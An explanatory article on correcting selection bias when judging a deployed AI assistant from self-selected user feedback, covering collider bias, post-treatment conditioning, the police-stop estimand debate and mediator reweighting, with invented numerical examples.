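# Estimating the quality of a deployed AI model from self-selected feedback, and which re-weighting corrections hold

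## How a deployed model shapes the feedback collected about it

Developers judge a deployed AI model largely by feedback, which includes ratings, votes, survey answers, complaints and traces of use. Feedback is self-selected when people decide for themselves whether to give it, and users of an AI model usually decide after seeing its answer. A user who gets a wrong answer may press the thumbs-down button, rephrase the question or close the window, and only the button press leaves a rating. The model's behaviour therefore affects both the quality of the service and whose experience enters the data.

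Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. The recorded cases differ systematically from the cases the analyst wants to know about. This bias can make a good model look poor. When a developer compares two versions, it can also create a false difference or hide a real one. Analysts usually weight the recorded cases to stand in for the missing ones, sometimes using events that came after the model's answer, such as a retry. Whether the weights work depends on how the cases went missing, which varies by feedback source.

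### Where feedback comes from and where cases go missing

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer are one of the most common ways to collect feedback. Product teams use the ratings to follow quality over time and to find failures worth reading, but answers that users don't rate are missing from this data. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google, and found that the developers had rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, drew two samples of about 100,000 Microsoft Copilot conversations each, one uniform and one of conversations with at least one thumbs rating. They did most of their analysis on the uniform sample because they suspected strong selection in the other.

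Figures on Anthropic's assistant Claude give that suspicion some support. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or decisions, and used an automatic screener to discard the clearly harmless ones. The screener kept 7.35% of a random sample of 1.5 million conversations and 21.6% of a sample of 5,000 conversations that users had rated. Differences in date may explain part of the gap, but rated conversations seem to be a different mix from ordinary ones, and Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing rates across the two.

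Some products collect pairwise preferences by showing a user two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes two uses for these preferences: evaluating models against each other, as on the public voting site Arena, and training. For training, developers fit a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the score at best a proxy for what people want. A bias in who voted can therefore pass into the score and from there into the next model. Votes are missing when users ignore the pair and carry on. Earlier turns usually have no vote either, because developers normally ask for a preference only on the last prompt of a conversation.

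Surveys can measure things that feedback buttons don't, such as whether people feel attached to an assistant. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) relies partly on 4,076 survey responses and cautions that users had to volunteer to respond. A survey of current users also misses people who have already stopped using the model.

Developers also have people read outputs. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own experts spend time with each new model before launch to catch what automatic tests miss. After launch there are far too many conversations to read, so a filter typically picks the ones that deserve attention, and reviewers never see the rest. Sharma and colleagues measured how much such a filter misses, using AI classifiers in place of human reviewers. They ran both the filter and the full classifiers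 on their 5,000 rated conversations and found that the filter had discarded 11.7% of those in which the full classifiers found a moderate or severe risk. They could measure this loss only because they also classified the conversations the filter had rejected.

Usage logs give an incomplete picture of quality, even though every interaction leaves an entry. Teams infer quality from them indirectly. For code completion, they count how often programmers accept a suggestion. For most products, they can also count how many users come back, but this takes time and doesn't show why people return or leave. Nam and colleagues instead used the sentiment of each follow-up message to rate the answer before it. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, but none for single-turn conversations, which were a third of all conversations. A user may stop after one turn because the answer was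 perfect or because it was hopeless. The study also left out users with ten or fewer requests, a threshold based on the median, so it excluded people who tried the assistant twice and gave up. Logs also lose entries as they age. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which is why Sharma and colleagues had to use the rated ones to study trends over a year.

The last source is the A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns versions of the model to users and compares the groups. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users before a release and judges the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such a test therefore has all the gaps of those kinds of feedback. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in an A/B test.

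### The terms, on one running case

Suppose a company randomly gives each user either the old or the new version of an assistant and wants to learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings which version serves people better.

The company is comparing two versions of its assistant. The *treatment*, A, is 1 for a user with the new version and 0 for a user with the old one. The *outcome*, Y, is the quality the company wants to know, which here is 1 if the assistant served the user well and 0 if it did not. *Selection*, S, marks whether the outcome reached the data, and is 1 for a user who left a rating and 0 for one who did not. Users who don't rate also have a Y, but the company cannot see it. We assume for now that users rate honestly, so a thumbs-up means Y=1.

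A *pre-treatment covariate*, X, is fixed before the model produces anything, such as the user's country, plan or first prompt. A *post-treatment factor*, L, is anything the model's behaviour can change, such as the length of the answer, a retry, a complaint or the time spent reading. Some variables are easy to misclassify. The user's second prompt is an L because the user wrote it after reading an answer. A topic label computed from the whole conversation is also an L because the conversation includes the model's answers.

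A *mediator* is a post-treatment factor through which the model affects the outcome. If the new version writes shorter answers and shorter answers serve people better, answer length is a mediator. Suppose the new version also ends each answer with "Did this help?" That question is a post-treatment factor too, but it is not a mediator if it only prompts people to give feedback and doesn't change the quality of the service.

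With E for an average and a vertical bar for "among those with", the company wants

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0],

the difference in quality between everyone given the new version and everyone given the old. Subtracting one average rating from the other gives

E[Y | A=1, S=1] − E[Y | A=0, S=1],

the same difference among raters only. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, make the point for a single system: the plain average of the ratings estimates E[Y | S=1], and nothing makes that equal to E[Y] when the decision to rate depends on quality.

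### Why a comparison among raters can show a false difference

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses these diagrams to list the ways two variables can become associated, apart from chance. One may cause the other. They may share a cause. For example, smokers are more likely to carry matches and to get lung cancer, so matches and lung cancer are associated although neither causes the other. Or the two variables may share an effect, and the analyst looks only at cases where that effect has a particular value.

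Restricting data to people who share an effect can create an association between its causes, even if those causes are unrelated in the whole population. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a genetic variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to be smokers, because something else probably caused their disease.

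In the running case the common effect is S, whether a person rates. The version (A) affects S through its closing question, and the quality of the service (Y) also affects S, which gives the path A → S ← Y. The invented counts below describe two versions that serve users equally well. People with a bad experience rate 10% of the time under either version. People with a good experience rate 2% of the time under the old version and 4% under the new one, because its closing question reminds them to.

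| Version | Well served | of whom rate (thumbs-up) | Badly served | of whom rate (thumbs-down) | Thumbs-up share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (A=0) | 8,000 | 160 | 2,000 | 200 | 44% |
| New (A=1) | 8,000 | 320 | 2,000 | 200 | 62% |

Both versions served 80% of their users well, but the ratings put both far below that and the new version 17 points ahead of the old one.

The false difference depends on how the version changes the two rating rates. If the closing question had doubled rating among badly served users too, the new version would have 320 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, again 44%. The level would still be badly wrong, but the comparison would come out right. If the question had stirred up only the badly served users, the new version would have scored 29% and looked much worse than the old. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary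 variables*, study both properties for yes-or-no variables like these. ("Collider" is the technical name for a common effect, where two arrows collide.)

This can happen even when users aren't reacting to quality, as long as something else affects both whether they rate the assistant and how well it serves them. Hernán and colleagues describe a drug trial in which patients drop out because of the drug's side effects or because of severe illness, which also worsens their prospects. A treated patient who stays despite the side effects is less likely to be severely ill, so the drug looks protective among those who remain even if it has no benefit. Similarly, if a new version of the assistant is slow, only patient people wait long enough to rate it, and they may be easier to serve well.

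### Random assignment does not repair it

Because the company assigned versions at random, the two groups of users were alike on average at assignment in every respect, including ones nobody measured. But users rate after assignment, and their version influences whether they do, so the raters in one group may differ from the raters in the other. Hernán and colleagues state that randomised trials are not free of selection bias from dropout, because the selection happens after randomisation.

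Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the mechanism with an imagined civics class that a school assigns at random to raise voter turnout. After the class, an analyst compares only students who have little interest in politics. Those who took the class and still have little interest are the hardest to reach, while those who didn't take it include many whom the class would have won over. The students who didn't take the class may well vote more, which would make it look harmful. This kind of error can be any size and go in either direction. Montgomery and colleagues found post-treatment conditioning in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals, so random assignment in a report on an AI model is weak evidence that the report avoids the problem.

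*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) divides people into those who would respond under either condition, those who would respond under only one or only the other, and those who would never respond. In the table of ratings, if the new version discourages nobody from rating, its 160 extra thumbs-up come from satisfied people who rate only when asked. Their counterparts who used the old version were just as satisfied but left no rating.

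Coppock's example is an experiment in which election officials received emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others, and the researchers then compared the friendliness of the replies. A reply that was never sent has no friendliness to measure, so the effect on friendliness is undefined for the many officials who would not have answered both senders. This problem does not arise with users of an assistant, because the model also served those who gave no feedback, well or badly. But the responses alone may still provide very little information. For officials who would have answered either sender, Coppock calculates that the effect on friendliness could lie anywhere from −66 to +65 percentage points without further assumptions.

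If people volunteer for a test before the company assigns them a version, the version cannot have influenced who volunteered. A comparison among all the volunteers is then fair, though its result may not apply to other users, who may differ from them. If people choose to take part after using their version, the version may have influenced that choice, so the comparison itself may be unfair.

One of Coppock's remedies is to redefine the outcome so that everyone has one, counting an unanswered email as not friendly. The company could likewise count thumbs-up per user assigned to each version. Randomisation protects that comparison, but the count depends on how often satisfied users click as well as on how many users are satisfied. In the table, the new version gets 320 thumbs-up per 10,000 users and the old one gets 160, though the only thing the new version did better was get satisfied users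 to click.

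## Decide what is to be estimated and find out how cases were selected

Counting thumbs-up per assigned user changes what the company is estimating. Analysts often make this kind of change without noticing, because "the effect of the new version on quality" has several meanings when only some people respond. Before choosing a correction, the company has to write down which average it wants and over whom. Then it has to work out why some cases ended up in the data and others didn't.

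### Three effects that can disagree

Let Y(1) be how a user would fare with the new version and Y(0) how the same user would fare with the old one. Every user has both values, but only one of them happens. Similarly, S(1) and S(0) indicate whether the user would leave a rating under each version.

The effect over all users is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across everyone. The effect over those who responded is the same average across the people whose ratings the company has, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S=1]. The effect over those who would respond under either version is the average across only the people with S(1)=1 and S(0)=1. The invented figures below, for 10,000 users, show how much the three effects can differ.

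| When these users rate | Users | Served well by old version | Served well by new version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under either version | 400 | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Only under the new version | 800 | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Under neither | 8,800 | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

The new version lowers quality by 3.2 points across all users, and by 10 points among people who would leave a rating whichever version they got. If the company gives each version to half of its users, it hears from all 400 habitual raters and from the 400 prompted raters who got the new version. Across those 800 people, the average effect of the new version is +5 points. The raw ratings show a 10-point gain, with 80% thumbs-up for the new version and 70% for the old.

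The effect over those who responded also depends on what share of users get the new version. If only a tenth get it, the company hears from 80 of the prompted raters instead of 400, and the effect becomes −5 points even though neither version has changed. This effect is therefore a poor basis for a release decision, which normally requires the effect over all users. The effect over those who would respond under either version is useful mainly in user studies, where analysts can put bounds on it.

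The raw gap of 10 points measures what Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, call the net treatment difference. This is the average outcome among people who would respond if everyone had the new version, minus the average among people who would respond if everyone had the old. Their example is an employer whose programme to reduce sick days also affects which employees stay. If the employer cares about sick days in whatever workforce it ends up with, the net difference is the right target. But it is generally not a causal effect, because it compares different people. A company that tracked satisfaction among its remaining subscribers, for example, could raise the figure by driving unhappy subscribers away.

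The target also needs a unit, such as the user or the conversation. A person with 200 conversations counts once in an average over users and 200 times in an average over conversations, so the two averages can differ when a new version suits only heavy users.

### The dispute over police stops

Political scientists and statisticians worked out many of these distinctions while debating police records. The records cover people officers stopped, but not those they saw and let pass. In the terms used here, the treatment is the civilian's race, the outcome is whether the officer uses force, and a case is selected when the officer stops the civilian.

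Many earlier studies compared how often police used force on stopped civilians of different races. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, explain how such comparisons can mislead. If officers stop white civilians only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop nonwhite civilians whatever they are doing, the stopped white civilians will be the more dangerous group. Officers will then use force on a larger share of them, and the records will seem to show bias against white people.

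Knox and colleagues sort encounters into those where officers would stop a civilian of either race, only a minority civilian, only a white civilian, or neither. They complain that researchers seldom say whether they want the effect of race over all encounters, the effect over recorded stops, or the direct effect of race once a stop has happened. The direct effect concerns what an officer would do if required to make the stop. Ratings rarely affect the outcome they record, since pressing a button doesn't change an answer the user has just read. But when a complaint brings in a human agent, the complaint that records the case also changes its outcome.

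Knox and colleagues applied their method to New York data from 2003 to 2013. They estimate that police handcuffed about 56,000 black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias and that 39% of uses of force against these groups were discriminatory, compared with 10,000 and 10% under the usual analysis. The method assumes that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass. It also needs an outside estimate of how many minority stops were discriminatory. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's later *Corrigendum* concerns the values of that input used to produce a table of force estimates, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

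Gaebler and five co-authors objected that "concerns about posttreatment bias may be misplaced", as quoted in Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). They argued mathematically that estimating the direct effect requires weaker assumptions than Knox and colleagues had claimed. It is enough that, among stopped people in the same recorded circumstances, race has no statistical link to the force they would face. In the blog post *Is this estimand really an average treatment effect?* (2020), Zhao accepts the mathematics but finds it hard to imagine policing in which this weaker condition holds and the stronger ones fail. Anyone who assumes that the raters of two model versions are comparable needs to give the same kind of explanation of how people come to rate.

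The blog post grew into *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020), which shows that the effect over recorded stops can have the wrong sign even with no hidden common causes. In one of its examples, officers would stop the civilian regardless of race in 10% of encounters, only if the civilian were a minority in 6%, and only if the civilian were white in 5%. They use force in 11% of minority stops and 10% of white stops. Minorities are therefore more likely to be stopped and more likely to face force once stopped, and over all encounters being a minority raises the risk of force by 0.26 percentage points.

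But minorities make up only 1% of encounters in this example, so nearly all the recorded stops that depended on race are of white people who would have been neither stopped nor subjected to force had they been minorities. The effect over recorded stops is −2.6 points. (The preprint gives −0.0039, which is the effect before dividing by the 15% of encounters that end in a stop.) The rollout share reverses the sign in the table of raters for the same reason.

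Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the ratio of the groups' risks over all encounters instead. If police use force only on people they stop, a group's risk is its chance of being stopped times the rate of force in its stops. The true ratio is the ratio in the records times a bias factor, the odds that a stop involves a minority civilian divided by the odds that an encounter does. If minorities account for 80% of stops and 25% of encounters, the factor is 12.

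In the New York data, the estimated risk for black civilians is 1.29 times that for white civilians when only the records are used. With the bias factor, the estimates range from 13.6 to 32.3 times, depending on the outside survey used for the racial mix of encounters. None of the surveys counts encounters in New York, and Zhao and colleagues call them crude approximations. The estimates also do not account for location and other circumstances. In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write that the naive approach may understate the effect by a factor of 10 or more. The direction of the error seems much better supported than its size.

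A developer knows exactly how many users had each version, so it has the denominators that the police researchers lacked. But it cannot assume the outcome was zero for everyone who left no record. The ratio method therefore works for outcomes that always leave a record, such as filing a complaint, but not for quality of service.

### Five ways into the data

Once the company has decided to estimate the effect over all users, it needs to know what leads people to rate. Each diagram below also contains the arrow A → Y, which represents the effect the company wants to measure.

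Sometimes a pre-treatment covariate, one fixed before the model acts, affects both selection and outcome (X → S and X → Y). For example, business customers may rate more often because their employers ask them to, and they may also bring harder tasks. Post-stratification by customer type then corrects the estimate for each version, provided that nothing else links rating to quality.

Whether people give feedback may also depend on a logged mediator, a variable through which the new version affects quality. Suppose the new version writes shorter answers, which serve people better and make them more likely to reach the rating buttons at the end. The diagram is A → L → Y with L → S, where A is the version, L is answer length, Y is how well the answer serves the person, and S is whether the person rates it. Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Generalized Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias*,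 simulated this structure as a vaccine trial. The vaccine prevents infection, infection causes headaches, and infected people are more likely to report whether they had one. The vaccine's true effect was to reduce headaches by 15 percentage points, but comparing only the people who reported gave a reduction of about 3 points.

Selection works differently when it depends on a logged common effect of version and outcome. Suppose the company asks for a rating whenever someone presses "Try again", and the new version displays that button more prominently. Badly served users press it more, and so do users of the new version (A → L ← Y, with L → S). In Zhang and Lu's simulation, a drug has no effect on malaria but causes fever, as malaria does, and people with fever are more likely to take the blood test. The true malaria rate is 40% both on and off the drug. Among people who take the test, their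 settings imply rates of about 57% on the drug and 68% off it, so the drug appears to work.

The role of a retry depends on how the company defines the outcome, Y. If Y is the quality of the first answer, the retry comes after Y and is a common effect. If Y is whether the user had what they needed by the end of the session, the retry is a mediator, because it may bring a better answer. Zhang and Lu prove that one formula recovers the effect in both cases, as long as the analyst knows L for everyone, including those who didn't respond.

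No such formula exists for outcome-dependent selection (Y → S), where people rate because the service was good or bad and the logs contain no variable through which quality affects the decision to rate. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*, illustrate this kind of selection with a study of education and income that includes only people with low incomes. The well-educated people in that sample tend to have something else holding their income down, so education appears to raise income less than it does.

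This kind of selection can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose the earlier rating rates, 2% of well-served users and 10% of badly served ones, apply to both versions. If the old version serves 80% of users well and the new one 90%, the thumbs-up shares are 44% and 64%, so a 10-point gain looks like a 20-point gain. The odds ratio is still correct. The odds of good service are 4 to 1 under the old version and 9 to 1 under the new, a ratio of 2.25, and the odds of a thumbs-up, 0.8 and 1.8, have the same ratio. Rohde and Hazlett note this exception, which medical researchers rely on when they recruit patients by disease. It no longer holds if the version itself changes the two rating rates by different factors, as the closing question did.

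The remaining path runs through something unlogged, U, that affects both rating and outcome (U → S and U → Y). U may be a trait, such as the patience of users who wait for a slow model, or a reaction, such as frustration that makes people write careless prompts and then complain about the answers. Weighting fails unless a logged factor blocks this path. If frustration leads to ratings only through retries, weighting on retries is enough, and Zhang and Lu prove that an unlogged common cause of L and Y does no harm in that case. If no logged factor blocks the path, Rohde and Hazlett suggest measuring the missing factor, finding a close proxy, or calculating how much the estimate would change under different assumptions about it.

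| Selection path | Diagram | Deployment example | Can weighting recover the effect over all users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-treatment covariate | X → S, X → Y | Business customers rate more and bring harder tasks | Yes, by post-stratification, with X known for all users |
| Logged mediator | A → L → Y, L → S | Short answers serve people better and attract more ratings | Yes, with L logged for all users and separate weights for each version |
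| Logged common effect | A → L ← Y, L → S | A retry triggers a request for a rating | Yes, on the same terms as for a mediator |
| Outcome itself | Y → S | Users click because the answer was bad | No; the odds ratio survives if nothing but Y affects rating |
| Unlogged trait or reaction | U → S, U → Y | Frustrated users prompt carelessly and complain more | No, unless logged factors block the route |

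Each "yes" also requires positivity and assumes that no other path is at work. Real products usually have several at once.

### When the version affects who responds

Rohde and Hazlett show that the version's influence on who rates does not, on its own, bias the comparison among raters. Nor does a trait that affects both quality and whether a user rates, if the version has no influence on who rates. The comparison is biased when both occur together, as with the slow version that only patient people wait to rate. If the company has measured the trait, it can remove the bias by comparing users who are alike in that trait.

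Their target is the effect over those who responded. Estimating it requires no data on non-responders and fewer assumptions than estimating the effect over all users. They also show pairs of diagrams that differ only in the direction of one arrow, where adjustment works in one and fails in the other. An analyst can easily choose the convenient diagram without meaning to, so it is worth also drawing the inconvenient one and checking whether the estimate is still valid under it.

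Mathur and Shpitser offer two rules for deciding whether a comparison among responders gives the effect over all users. Z stands for the covariates the analyst holds fixed.

- Among people who would respond under a given version, the version they actually received is unrelated to how the given version would serve them, once Z is fixed.
- Whether people would respond under a given version is unrelated to how that version would serve them, once Z is fixed.

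In an A/B test, random assignment satisfies the rule about the version received, so only the rule about responding is still in question. If that rule fails, the comparison still measures the net treatment difference, but this may differ from the effect over all users.

Mathur and Shpitser allow only pre-treatment covariates in Z. They argue that removing selection bias never requires adjusting for anything the treatment affects, and that doing so can add bias. In Zhang and Lu's vaccine simulation, side effects make headaches 10 points more common with the vaccine among both infected and uninfected people. Averaging those two differences gives +10, but the true effect is −15 because the vaccine also prevents infections, a benefit the average leaves out.

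The claim that such adjustment is never needed is harder to defend, because in the vaccine and malaria examples the effect is recoverable even though no pre-treatment covariate separates selection from outcome. Zhang and Lu point out that the published rules apply to particular formulas, so another formula may still work for a diagram that breaks a rule. The usual formula uses the same distribution of L for both versions, while a correction that goes back to Pearl's *Generalizing Experimental Findings* (2015) uses a separate distribution for each.

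### What an analyst can learn from the logs

The easiest check is to compare response rates by version. If 3% of users rate the old version and 5% rate the new one, and chance can't explain the gap, the version affects who responds. Equal rates don't rule out such an effect, since a new version may prompt some people to rate and discourage just as many others.

Comparing response rates across values of L shows which events predict whether people leave a rating. If 6% of people who retried leave one, against 1% of everyone else, retries predict selection, and the analyst should consider weighting on them. If the rates still differ between versions among people who retried, the version also affects who rates in some other way, and inverse probability weights need a separate response rate for each version. The same comparison shows where positivity fails, for example because nobody rated a very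 long answer from the new version, which leaves no ratings to weight up.

Such checks cannot test the separation condition. The condition requires that people with the same version, covariates and logged events fared equally well on average whether or not they rated, and the company has no outcomes for those who didn't rate. Knox and colleagues have the same problem with one of their assumptions, which they say nobody can test, even indirectly, without data on people the police did not stop.

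Suppose 1,000 users of the new version all got answers of similar length and never retried. A hundred of them rated, and 60 gave a thumbs-up. Under the separation condition, the version also served 60% of the other 900 well. But that share might be 90% if most of the 900 were satisfied and saw no reason to click, or only 10% if most of them gave up. The true quality for all 1,000 would be 60%, 87% or 15%, and the logs would be identical in all three cases.

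## Re-weighting on what happened after the model acted

Post-stratification works well when users are grouped by facts the model can't change. If business customers leave half the ratings but make up a tenth of the users, the analyst averages the ratings for each customer type separately and gives business customers a tenth of the weight. Pearl notes that eighteenth-century demographers used this calculation to predict a population's mortality from death rates at each age.

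But whether someone rates may depend mostly on an event after the model's answer, such as a retry or a failed task. Post-stratifying on such an event can make an improvement look like a loss. The remedy is to use separate shares for each version. In an A/B test, this remedy depends mainly on the separation condition, which we cannot confirm from the logs.

### An assistant that finishes more tasks

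Suppose a company randomly gives 10,000 users the old version of an assistant and another 10,000 the new one. Each user sets one task, and the company logs whether the assistant finished it (L=1) or not (L=0). The outcome Y is whether the user is satisfied, and users who leave a rating report it honestly. Under both versions, 2% of users with a finished task leave a rating, compared with 10% of users with an unfinished one.

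| Version | Task | Users | Satisfied | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Finished | 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) | 100 | 90 |
| Old | Unfinished | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) | 500 | 150 |
| New | Finished | 8,000 | 6,800 (85%) | 160 | 136 |
| New | Unfinished | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 200 | 40 |

The company sees every column except the one for satisfied users. The old version satisfies 60% of its users and the new one 72%, but the raw ratings give 40% and 49%. Both estimates are too low because users with unfinished tasks leave most of the ratings, and the measured gain is 9 points instead of 12.

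An analyst who wants to correct this might post-stratify on L, using

Σₗ E[Y | A=a, L=l, S=1] × P(L=l),

where Σₗ means a sum over the values of L. The assistant finished 13,000 of the 20,000 tasks, so P(L=1) is 0.65.

- Old version: 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.69
- New version: 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.62

The new version now looks 7 points worse, although it is 12 points better.

The calculation mistakenly uses the same share of finished tasks, 65%, for both versions. The old version finished 50% of its tasks and the new one 80%, so using a common share removes the new version's main advantage. The result is a weighted average of the differences within each group, −5 points for finished tasks and −10 for unfinished ones, and any other common share would also give a result between −10 and −5. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, make the same point about a treatment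 that works partly through a biological marker. Its overall effect is a simple average of its effects at each level of the marker only if the treatment leaves the marker unchanged.

A version can score lower in both groups without serving anyone worse. Suppose the tasks differ in difficulty, which the company doesn't log.

| Difficulty | Users per version | Old version finishes? | New version finishes? | Satisfied, old | Satisfied, new |
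|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | Yes | Yes | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Medium | 3,000 | No | Yes | 1,100 | 2,300 |
| Hard | 2,000 | No | No | 400 | 400 |

These figures add up to the ones in the previous table. The new version finishes the medium tasks too, and users with medium tasks are harder to please than users with easy ones, so satisfaction with finished tasks drops from 90% to 85%. Only hard tasks remain unfinished, so satisfaction with unfinished tasks drops from 30% to 20%. Yet no group of users is worse off with the new version. Montgomery and colleagues warn experimenters not to control for potential mediators because doing so can lead to this kind of error.

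### Pearl's formula, line by line

Let L(a) be whether the assistant would finish a user's task under version a, Y(a) whether the user would be satisfied, and S(a) whether the user would leave a rating. The company wants to estimate E[Y(a)], the share of all users who would be satisfied if everyone had version a.

The average over all users is the average within each group times the group's share:

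E[Y(a)] = Σₗ E[Y(a) | L(a)=l] × P(L(a)=l)

This is the law of total probability, which holds however users are divided into groups and requires no assumptions about the assistant or its users.

The company doesn't know how satisfied the silent users are. It therefore replaces the average for everyone in a group with the average for those in the group who would rate:

= Σₗ E[Y(a) | L(a)=l, S(a)=1] × P(L(a)=l)

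This step assumes that raters and silent users with the same L are equally satisfied on average (the separation condition) and that every group has some ratings (positivity).

Everything so far describes what would happen if all users had version a. The company only knows what happened to the users who got it. Because it assigned versions at random, those users are a fair sample of all users. What happened to them is also what would happen to them under version a, an assumption that statisticians call consistency. The company can therefore use its logs:

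= Σₗ E[Y | A=a, L=l, S=1] × P(L=l | A=a)

This is mediator reweighting. It differs from post-stratification only in the last term, which is the share of finished or unfinished tasks under version a instead of under both versions together.

- Old version: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.60
- New version: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72

The derivation also applies when Y is a survey score or a vote between two answers instead of a thumbs-up, provided that the same assumptions hold.

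In one of Pearl's examples, a study recruits more people from some locations than from others. Location affects a biological marker, which affects the outcome. The researchers can post-stratify on location if they recorded it, and they need the marker only if they didn't. A developer should likewise use a pre-treatment covariate such as country if it is enough to explain which users leave ratings.

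### S-ignorability and S-admissibility

The separation condition in the derivation, *S-admissibility*, requires Y(a) to be unrelated to S(a) among people who would have the same L under version a. It resembles an older assumption that Pearl calls *S-ignorability*, which requires Y(a) to be unrelated to S among people with the same observed L, whichever version they had. The two coincide when selection and the weighting factor are both pre-treatment, since neither then depends on the version.

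Pearl explains the difference with an example about education. Schooling and job training both raise a person's skill, and only skill affects salary. Among people with the same schooling and skill, training does not help predict salary, so S-admissibility holds. S-ignorability concerns what people with a given skill today would earn with a different amount of schooling. Their skill would then be different too, and would depend on their training. Training is therefore related to that hypothetical salary, so S-ignorability fails.

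Even when S-ignorability holds, post-stratification can fail. In Pearl's third scenario, a treatment can cause complications, and people with complications are more likely to enter the database. The finished-task example has the same structure, with unfinished tasks as the complications. Because rating depends only on L, both assumptions hold, and the following equation is true:

E[Y(a)] = Σₗ E[Y(a) | L=l, S=1] × P(L=l)

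But the company can't calculate the average in the equation. Of the 7,000 users with unfinished tasks, 2,000 had the new version and 5,000 had the old. The equation requires the share of all 7,000 who would be satisfied with the new version. According to the table of task difficulty, that is 3,100, or 44%, because the new version would have finished many of the tasks that the old one didn't. An analyst who post-stratifies instead uses 20%, the share satisfied among the 2,000 who had the new version. For finished tasks, the correct share is 87%, not 85%. With 87% and 44%, the equation gives the correct answer of 72%, but no A/B test can supply those two shares, because nobody sees how users of the old version would have fared with the new one.

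### Versions that users choose for themselves

Some products let people pick a model from a menu, so the users of each version may differ from the start. Zhang and Lu (2025), in *On the Graphical Rules for Recovering the Average Treatment Effect*, the December 2025 revision of the paper with the malaria and vaccine simulations, prove a more general theorem that covers this case. Their formula applies mediator reweighting among users with the same pre-treatment covariates X, then averages over X:

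E[Y(a)] = Σₓ P(X=x) Σₗ E[Y | A=a, L=l, X=x, S=1] × P(L=l | A=a, X=x)

It holds if three conditions are true among users with the same X:

- Y(a) is unrelated to S(a), among users with the same L(a).
- Y(a) is unrelated to the version a user received, among users with the same L(a) and S(a).
- L(a) is unrelated to the version a user received.

The condition on S(a) is the separation condition. The other two conditions exclude hidden reasons why one version's users would have been more satisfied, or had more tasks finished, whichever version they used. For instance, if experienced users prefer the new version and also write clearer instructions, X has to include experience. Random assignment guarantees these other two conditions, so an A/B test needs only separation, consistency and positivity.

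Selection may also depend directly on the version, as long as the version changes the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same L by the same factor.

Earlier rules did not cover cases like the finished-task example. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl proposed a criterion that allows a post-treatment factor only if it has no remaining link to the outcome among people with the same treatment and pre-treatment covariates. Whether the assistant finished the task has such a link, so it fails the criterion. But the criterion applies to a formula with common weights, so it does not rule out mediator reweighting.

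Breskin, Cole and Hudgens (2018), in *A Practical Example Demonstrating the Utility of Single-world Intervention Graphs*, had already derived mediator reweighting for trials in which a vaccine often causes pain at the injection site and people with pain are more likely to drop out. Poor health, which the researchers don't measure, makes both pain and the disease more likely. The pain doesn't affect whether someone gets the disease, so it is not a mediator, and it isn't a result of the disease either. The formula still works, so the name "mediator reweighting" is slightly misleading, because L only has to satisfy the conditions, whether or not it is a mediator.

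### The same correction as weights on individual ratings

The company can get the same result by inverse probability weighting. Two percent of users with finished tasks left a rating, so each of those ratings stands for 50 users. Each rating of an unfinished task stands for 10.

- Old version: 90 × 50 + 150 × 10 = 6,000 satisfied users out of 10,000
- New version: 136 × 50 + 40 × 10 = 7,200 satisfied users out of 10,000

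A handful of ratings with a weight of 50 can move the estimate a lot, so weighting makes it less precise.

Zhang and Lu's general form is

E[Y(a)] = E[ 1(A=a) × S × Y / ( P(S=1 | L, X, A) × P(A=a | X) ) ],

where 1(A=a) is 1 for users who had version a and 0 for everyone else. The denominator is the chance of a rating times the chance of having that version, which is one half in the example. Dividing the weighted total by the number of users gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the Hájek estimator, which has a slight bias but usually varies less from sample to sample.

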